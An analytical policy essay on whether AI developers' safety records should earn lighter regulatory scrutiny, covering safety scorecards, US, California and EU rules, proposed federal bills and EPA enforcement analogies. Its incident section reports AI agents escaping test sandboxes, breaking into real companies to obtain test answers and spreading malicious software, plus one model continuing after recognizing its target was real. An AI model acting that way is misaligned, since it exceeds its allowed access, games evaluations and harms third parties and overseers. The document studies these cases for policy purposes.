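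The method also can't record a broken promise. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was doing something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A regulator deciding how far to trust a developer would want to know about such contradictions.

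Vague promises make breaches hard to establish. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a dispute over Google DeepMind's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" a commitment Google had made at an international summit, and the company replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A regulator could record the report's date as a fact, but would have to interpret the promise to decide whether Google had broken it.

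### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected the evidence, mostly from public sources, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew about. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

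The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and with the summer 2025 grades. The summer grades come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI lead new AI safety index* and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
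| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The same three companies led every time. Smaller changes in score mean little, because the institute changed some of the experts and indicators between editions. OpenAI's latest score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI's score fell further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but the company also left the survey unanswered for the first time, so the experts had less information about it.

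The overall grade combines kinds of evidence that a regulator should keep apart. Some indicators concern past conduct, such as how a company responded to incidents, and others concern present practices, such as its policy on whistleblowers. The grade for current harms draws partly on benchmark results for the company's main model, which is model-level evidence. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which shows its position on a policy question but is little evidence of whether it reports its test results honestly.

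The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't always tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing much of what it does.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The complaint is fair for some indicators, but Mistral could publish a safety framework without changing how it releases models. The Independent reported that Google and OpenAI responded to the winter edition by describing their safeguards. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. The institute warned in 2025 that it was judging Chinese companies by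 norms of voluntary disclosure that matter much less in China, and it now gives the experts background on Chinese regulation.

The evidence behind the grades may be more useful to a regulator than the grades themselves. For example, the 2026 edition records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. A regulator can check this by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies, even if it disagrees with the experts' views.

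### AI agents that left their tests

The most serious outcomes in a developer's 2026 record would come from safety testing. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. The company had been testing several models' hacking ability, including that of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, with some safeguards turned down. The models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had also entered four accounts on other services. In early August, it reported two more escapes from tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

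OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found. In each, a different model broke into a different organization's systems during hacking exercises run with an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left them connected.

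The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't, and malicious software it published ran on 15 real computers. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

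Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. If a model is poorly aligned, its successor may be better, but a company that doesn't check whether its test environments are sealed risks the same accident with every model it tests. The earliest intrusions happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner noticed them until late July. A regulator should therefore treat the incidents as evidence about Anthropic's practices at the time as well as about the three models.

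All of these models were running without some or all of the public versions' safeguards, and some were not public at all. A regulator that counted only releases without a serious incident, as in the calculations with ten clean releases, would miss all these cases.

The scorecards also missed these incidents. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its experts gave Anthropic the highest grade before anyone knew that at least one Anthropic model had already broken into a real company.

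Government inquiries may eventually provide better evidence, because investigators can demand internal documents and the people who compile scorecards can't. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating both companies and wanted documents about incidents and safeguards. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover the tests involved, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). An open investigation doesn't establish that a company did anything wrong, so a regulator shouldn't record it as wrongdoing.

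### Why a careful developer can look worse

Suppose one developer's models break into four outside systems in a year. The developer searches its records, then finds and publishes three of the cases. A rival's models break into twenty systems, but the rival hardly searches and finds only one. The public record will show three incidents for the first developer and one for the second.

Something like this could easily have happened in 2026. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic hadn't searched, its public record might still contain none of these cases. Even its deliberate search missed a fourth case, which it came across later.

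A regulator can partly correct for this by recording how hard each developer looked. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's July account gives no comparable total, so the two statements don't show which company's models broke out more often. It also matters who found the incident. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's intrusion itself, so that case would have become public even if OpenAI had been less candid. Incidents that outsiders discover are a fairer basis for comparing companies, although they leave out harm that only the developer can see.

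Public databases don't solve the problem, because they mostly repeat what companies and journalists have already reported. The OECD's incident monitor includes an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). According to the entry's AI-written summary, the incidents led Anthropic to halt training temporarily. In its July statement, Anthropic mentioned only a halt to its hacking tests. The training halt may have come later, but a regulator would have to check with the company before relying on that claim.

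The developers' abilities also distort the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest scores on the White House commitments and the two highest grades in the latest safety index, but they also have these intrusions on their records. The more likely explanation is that both companies test very capable models on hacking and publish more of what goes wrong, rather than that good conduct leads to more incidents.

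### What costly decisions reveal

Voluntary acts that put a company at a disadvantage are harder to fake than promises. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

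Such an act is evidence that a developer is careful only if careless developers are less likely to do it. Suppose an evaluator thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 30% of careful developers would accept such a delay, compared with 10% of careless ones. The delay should then raise the evaluator's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to 75%. If careless developers would often delay too, perhaps because their chips weren't ready or they wanted good publicity, the delay is much weaker evidence.

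It is hard to judge from outside how much Anthropic gave up by this delay. The company continued its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic had also earlier weakened its pledge to pause. The two decisions are compatible, since a company may prefer to choose when it pauses, but they suggest that a regulator can't count on Anthropic to delay again.

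Anthropic's disclosure of intrusions that the victims had missed is probably more useful to an evaluator, because it directly concerns whether the company reports bad news. But Anthropic began looking for intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement, when others had also become more likely to look.

### How much the developer's name predicts

A developer's record can help predict its next model only if models from the same developer resemble each other more than they resemble other companies' models. Several recent comparisons have found conflicting evidence on whether they do.

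*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found almost no difference between developers. It had AI agents trade with each other and measured how many of their emails were deceptive, manipulative or otherwise misaligned. The standard deviation in the table measures how much one company's models differ from each other.

| Developer | Models | Average share of misaligned emails | Standard deviation among its models |
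|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.2% | 12.7 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.2% | 12.8 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.9% | 4.6 points |

The typical spread within a developer was 10 points, while the spread between the three developers' averages was only 2.2 points. That 2.2-point spread could be due to chance, because averages based on so few models would have an expected spread of about 5.5 points even if the developers were identical.

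*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) found a clearer pattern with a fill-in-the-blank test of 18 models from six developers. The test measured failings such as flattery, overconfidence and treating a weak argument as equal to a strong one. On 14 such measures, Anthropic's models had the best or second-best average 13 times, and Meta's had the worst of five developers 10 times. These results are weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be, because the measures overlap: five concern forms of sycophancy, and two are versions of the same test. One small model also accounts for much of Meta's poor showing. On most measures, scores varied about as much within developers as between them.

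These figures allow rough estimates of *K* in the actuaries' credibility formula, and the two studies give very different ones. *K* is the variance (the standard deviation squared) within developers divided by the variance between developers that remains after subtracting what chance would produce. With about three models per developer and equal spreads within and between developers, Bosnjakovic's results imply a *K* of about 1.5, so three earlier models would deserve two-thirds of the weight. In the trading study, the differences between developers are no larger than chance would produce, so *K* is infinite and a developer's earlier models deserve no weight.

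Neither study followed developers over time in enough detail to test a forecast. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, came closer by having 25 models from seven developers play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The developer's identity explained more of the differences in cooperation than a model's size or generation did. Yet over three generations, cooperation fell from 50% to 39% and then 6% in OpenAI's "mini" models, while it rose from 8% to 29% and then 57% in Google's "Flash" models. An evaluator who ranked the two companies by their earlier models would have predicted the wrong order for the latest ones.

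Some developers' models were more consistent. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, although its two small ones did so only about 40% of the time. Cooperation in a game isn't the same as safety, but *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which tested 21 models with public weights, also found stability. Three generations of Meta's Llama models produced harmful answers to fewer than 0.12% of hostile prompts on one benchmark. However, the study covered too few generations to establish that model families differ, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not last if a company changes its training goals.

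Companies also sell models of very different quality at the same time. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) measured how often AI agents broke rules while doing business tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were in the best group, with violations in 22% to 24% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same two companies, were in the worst group, with violations in more than half. Sonnet 5 also did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. In *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of misbehaving agents, the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 had misalignment rates of 14.3% and 18.5%, compared with 12.5% for the full model. In cases like these, a regulator that judged a small model by the larger model's record would underestimate its risk.

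Some differences between companies are large. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 models in difficult scenarios, two Claude models passed about 90% of the time and Mistral's models less than half the time. Mistral also came last in the safety index. On Bosnjakovic's measures, however, its average rank was better than Google's or Meta's, so a developer that comes last in one comparison can do better in another. *DeepSight* (2026) found that individual models' rankings also varied between tests, and none of the 14 models it tested led on more than two kinds of danger.

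Results for the same model can also mislead. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether agents under pressure to meet a target would break rules. Claude Opus 4.7 never did, while xAI's Grok 4.20 did in 62.8% of runs. Opus 4.7 is also the model that kept attacking a real company after recognizing that it was real. The benchmark didn't test that situation, and even with no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on Opus 4.7's failure rate was 8.8%.

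Bosnjakovic concludes that a developer's typical behavior is "a prior rather than a substitute for measurement," which seems right for the traits in these tests. It is unknown whether that behavior is even a useful prior for serious flaws, because none of these studies used a developer's earlier models to predict how its next one would behave and then checked the prediction.

### The data a real test would need

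A proper test of whether a developer's record predicts its next model's safety results would use a fixed set of safety tests, kept secret so that developers couldn't train for them. An outside body would run the tests on every major release from every developer, including small models. Before each new model arrived, researchers would write down three forecasts of its results, one based on the developer's earlier models, one on the average for all developers, and one on other companies' models of similar ability. If the first forecast were no more accurate than the other two, the developer's record would not have improved the prediction.

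Researchers would also need to compare records with real incidents. For each developer, they would need to know how many runs or conversations it had monitored, how it had searched them, who had found each incident and how serious it was. They could then test whether one year's conduct scores predicted the incidents that outsiders discovered the next year.

Even with perfect data, there are very few companies to compare. The latest safety index covers nine, so the correlation between conduct and later incidents would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A weaker correlation could be real and still take years to detect.

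## What current AI rules and proposals ask of developers and of models

The US government, California and the European Union have made rules for frontier models without waiting for that evidence, and Congress is considering more. None of the three sets of rules now in operation formally offers developers lighter scrutiny for a clean safety record.

Two of the three use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough sign of how capable the model is.

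| Rules | What triggers them | Main evidence they call for |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US, June 2026) | A model's hacking ability on a classified test | Early government access to the model, if the developer volunteers it |
| Senate Bill 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | A published report on each new model, plus a safety framework from large developers |
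| AI Act (EU) | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or one that the European Commission designates | Tests and a risk assessment of the model, security measures and incident reports |

### The federal order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It told security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."

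"Trusted partners" are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a model early so that they can strengthen their defenses before attackers have the same tool. The term does not refer to developers that have earned trust with a good record. The developer and the government choose the partners together.

A developer's safety history has no role in the order. A company with ten clean releases faces the same benchmark as a newcomer, and neither has to supply information about past incidents or internal controls. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify for review. The order's 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, which is close to the EU Code's minimum for most tests.

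The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that reviewing models early could help agencies find dangerous abilities sooner. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

The order states that it is not intended to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without authority from Congress.

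### Two interrupted releases

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version of Mythos for general use. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and these covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic said the rule was so complex to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everyone.

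The government apparently acted on a report from Amazon that a jailbreak could defeat Fable's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and they had assured it the model was safe, according to Londoño's (2026) commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*. After weeks of private negotiations, the government let Fable return with stricter safeguards that send more requests to weaker models.

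OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted them. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional.

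Nothing public suggests that either company's safety record affected these decisions. The jailbreak report was evidence about the model itself, though thin. Apart from its safety record, Anthropic had been in a legal and political fight with the Defense Department since February, and the administration was trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk." Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

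The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence that the models' abilities mattered, because OpenAI had no such public quarrel with the government and had signed its own contract with the Defense Department. However, OpenAI only had to delay its broad launch by 12 days, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated Anthropic more harshly because of the dispute or because Fable was already public when the report arrived.

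### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by August 1 but didn't publish it. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A developer that knows what reviewers want can prepare a better submission, as experienced applicants do in drug review. The selected companies therefore gained an advantage unrelated to how safe their models were.

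The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, points out that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress article, also by Conner, warns that a president could use such a system to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. It proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

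Londoño opposes approval by an agency like the FDA, but considers the White House's approach worse in some ways. The FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and a company can challenge its decisions. If the White House blocks a model, the developer has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the order's goals and proposes two fixes. The NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch its errors. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centers don't depend on developers' fees, which avoids the conflict of interest that damaged credit ratings. But the government funds them, and some already work for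 the agencies whose judgments they would check. The federation also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to the most capable models is valuable and the order has no rule for who deserves it.

The government has a case for moving quickly and keeping some things secret. The order says it aims to get the most secure technology into use fast without "overly burdensome regulation," and a voluntary review could begin within months, whereas a new law might take years. A public hacking benchmark would also show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't explain why the government can't publish the procedure, the grounds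 for blocking a model or the way to appeal.

Federal demands have since expanded to cover companies as well as models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### California's trust in developers

SB 53 requires evidence about both the model and the developer. Any frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks in the report and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

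California law requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

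These duties stay the same whether a developer has complied for years or violated them. A developer's reputation could still matter a great deal in practice, because nobody routinely checks whether developers follow their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, a company with a good reputation may never be checked. That would benefit the company more than most formal kinds of credit for reputation, though nobody would have decided to allow it.

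Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise criticizes the act for including no mandatory independent audits and no power to prohibit a release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An expert group then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

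Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on how to put SB 53 into practice, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim. A developer gets this trust on the day it first trains a frontier model, regardless of its past conduct.

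The two accounts of verification conflict less than they seem to. California can investigate a suspicious claim, but it doesn't carry out regular inspections that would give it reason to suspect one. The Carnegie report concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, California will have much more information on which to base its trust than ways to check that information. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. The law covers both companies.

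New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state and international rules largely require the same practices, such as risk assessment and public disclosure, but differ in what they govern.

### What signing the EU Code earns

The EU's AI Act attaches its main duties to the model. If a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (large-scale harm across the EU), its developer must run and document evaluations, including adversarial tests. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any new model above the compute threshold, even if its developer has complied fully for years. The Code of Practice has one shortcut, for models that resemble an earlier one, and it depends on the models rather than the company's record.

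The EU offers something close to reputational credit to developers that sign the Code. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission promised signatories "increased trust" and said it would focus on whether they follow the Code. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission can take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

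Signing makes it easier for a developer to prove compliance, but the developer must still test each model. It also gives the Commission a detailed list of promises to check, so a breach is easier to establish than it was under the vague White House commitments. This concession to signatories is therefore fairly safe as long as the Commission checks that they keep their promises.

Signing the Code, however, is a promise and gives little evidence of how a developer has behaved. Mistral signed the Code and xAI signed its safety chapter, and both later got an F in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and got a D+. The index is an imperfect measure, but these cases don't suggest that developers who sign are more careful than those who don't. The Commission would have better grounds for trust if it relied on reports that had proved accurate when someone checked them.

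### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate by company. They argue that training compute is a poor trigger for regulation, because a developer can greatly improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, and because better methods produce the same ability with less training. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and, as computing gets cheaper, cover harmless ones. They prefer a trigger based on a company's spending on AI research, which the company would find harder to reduce without falling behind. Spending also identifies the few organizations whose security and internal use of AI matter most, whichever model they are working on.

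Congress has taken up much of this idea in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first proposed in July 2026. The first version had three levels, and each included the duties of the levels below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The financial thresholds apply to a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

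| Developer | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A safety framework; a yearly independent audit of whether the company follows it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier |

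A sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte defended the spending thresholds as a way to spare startups. They do spare startups, but a company that spent $900 million over three years could also train a model as dangerous as a larger rival's without needing a framework or an audit. The compute threshold at the lowest level would cover some such models, but a small company could stay below it by training its model on a larger model's answers.

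The bill also shows that the criteria for whom to cover do little to determine what evidence is required. It uses a company's finances to decide who needs an audit, but still requires a separate report on every new model. The EU uses the model's training to decide who is covered, then asks for a company-wide safety framework through the Code.

Spending thresholds work against giving developers credit for a good track record. The largest developers tend to have the longest records and would gain the most if clean releases earned them lighter scrutiny, but under this bill they would get the most scrutiny because of their size.

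### A developer's history in the three federal bills

By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals before it: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals and describe no exemption or faster route in any of them for developers with good records.

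The July FRONTIER Act would have created an official record for each developer, containing incident reports, yearly audits and the reasons for any major change to its safety framework. This would have been much better evidence of conduct than today's scorecards, because outsiders would have checked some of it. But the summary includes no requirement that the regulator inspect developers with worse records more often. An emergency order to suspend a model would have required a written finding that this particular model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The final order would have expired after 90 days unless the government made a new finding.

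The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), attached a defined consequence only to the verifier's track record. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act on it. A verifier could try to protect itself by reporting every conceivable fault, as rating agencies seem to have done after the Dodd-Frank Act, but a long list of vague warnings would not meet the requirement to recommend an adequate remedy.

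The regulator would also have to revoke a verifier's license if new technology had made its methods obsolete, however well they had worked on earlier models. The bill's drafters evidently recognized that past success proves little about a new kind of model, at least when writing rules for verifiers.

The revised FRONTIER Act drops the July version's ban on new state rules in the same area and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

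Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It goes further than the FRONTIER Act by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Private verifiers would do the assessments, as in the FRONTIER Act. Their account mentions no provision for counting a developer's earlier approvals toward the next one, though the FDA's history suggests that a regulator can come to favor familiar applicants without such a rule.

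The SAFE AI Act would rely least on what developers report. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or the public could use them, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans in charge of AI research.

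Evaluators who work inside a company would see things that an outside tester with ten days' access can't, such as how staff use an unreleased model. They would also get to know the people they were judging, so the government would probably need to rotate evaluators between companies or have others repeat some of their tests.

The bill's sponsors cite the industry's history as a reason to regulate every frontier developer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, and wants a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise." Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited similar incidents in a September letter to the Senate calling for mandatory, independent audits.

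A law that gave lighter scrutiny to the developers with the best safety grades would have given it to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were involved in the best-known escapes. Without such a law, a careful developer might complain that it faces stricter scrutiny because of its rivals' mistakes.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about ten more models in that time.

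## Adjusting scrutiny to a developer's record

US pollution and aviation regulators have long watched some companies more closely because of their records, usually while still inspecting all of them. Their results can help guide an AI regulator that wants to do the same.

### How two inspection groups make small fines go further

In the 1980s, economists were puzzled by how often American firms obeyed pollution rules. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of obeying, yet firms complied a good part of the time. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington proposed that firms complied because getting caught could bring closer inspection and higher fines for years afterwards, in addition to the immediate fine.

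Harrington's regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one lightly and the other closely. If inspectors catch a firm in the first group breaking the rules, the regulator moves it to the second, where fines are also higher. The firm can return to the first group after inspectors find it complying.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $10,000 a year, the law limits fines to $20,000, and the regulator can afford to inspect 16% of firms each year. If it chooses them at random, a violator's expected fine is $3,200 a year, so no firm complies. Firms would comply only if the fine were more than $62,500. By dividing firms into two groups, the regulator can get more of them to comply with the same number of inspections.

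| | Lightly inspected group | Closely inspected group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each year | 10% | 40% |
| Penalty for a violation | A warning and a move to the other group | $20,000 |
| Reward for passing an inspection | None | Return to the other group |
| Cheapest choice for the firm | Violate | Comply |
| Average stay | 10 years | 2.5 years |

A firm that always violates ends up in the closely inspected group permanently and pays an average of $8,000 a year in fines. A firm that complies while in that group pays $10,000 a year there, but leaves after two and a half years on average and then pays nothing for about ten years. Its average cost over the whole cycle is $2,000 a year. It therefore complies under close inspection, even though the expected fine there is less than the cost of compliance. At any time about a fifth of firms are complying, compared with none under random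 inspection.

In this example, every firm in good standing is breaking the rules and has a clean record only because inspectors haven't caught it recently. If the regulator also fined first violations, firms with low compliance costs would comply in both groups, but the others would still break the rules until inspectors caught them.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a cheaper way to target inspections. The regulator moves firms into the closely inspected group at random, rather than after a violation, and moves each one out only after it passes an inspection.

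In the laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants moved between two such groups, and their compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. *Regulatory Dealing* suggests a rival explanation for the original puzzle, which is that the EPA may overlook some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

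### What escalation does to air pollution

The EPA's enforcement of air pollution law works much like Harrington's model. In 2011 a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals at a large Texas oil refinery, and regulators classified the refinery as a "high priority violator." When it had a minor release the next year, they doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery then invested twice in pollution control, and in 2013 it went back to ordinary scrutiny.

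*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much this escalation achieves. It uses seven years of records from nearly all plants in heavily polluting industries to estimate the burden that inspections, fines, high-priority status and new equipment place on plants, then simulates a system without escalation. In the simulation, pollution damage is 164% higher if total fines stay the same, and keeping damage at its actual level takes 519% more in fines.

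In an earlier version of the paper, Blundell and colleagues estimated that high-priority status cost the average plant as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter, perhaps because it hurt the plant's standing with its neighbors. They also found that making fines escalate even faster would change little.

These results come from a simulation, so they depend on the researchers' assumptions about how plants make decisions. They are still the best evidence that penalties work better when regulators consider a company's record. They support penalizing companies for a bad record, but they don't support exempting companies that have a good one. Plants in good standing could still expect regular inspections, and violations were common enough for regulators to learn which plants needed more attention.

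### Performance Track: rewarding the good performers

The EPA also ran a voluntary rewards program, Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009 for facilities that it considered environmental leaders. A facility had to have a satisfactory compliance record and a system for managing its environmental effects, and it had to promise further improvements. In return it got public recognition and a low priority for routine inspections.

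In 2007 the EPA's inspector general sampled 30 Performance Track members and found that only two had kept all their promises. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, 2014), based on interviews and a large survey of facilities, found little support for the EPA's claim that the program had attracted the top performers. Members stood out more for their eagerness to deal with the government and the public than for their environmental results.

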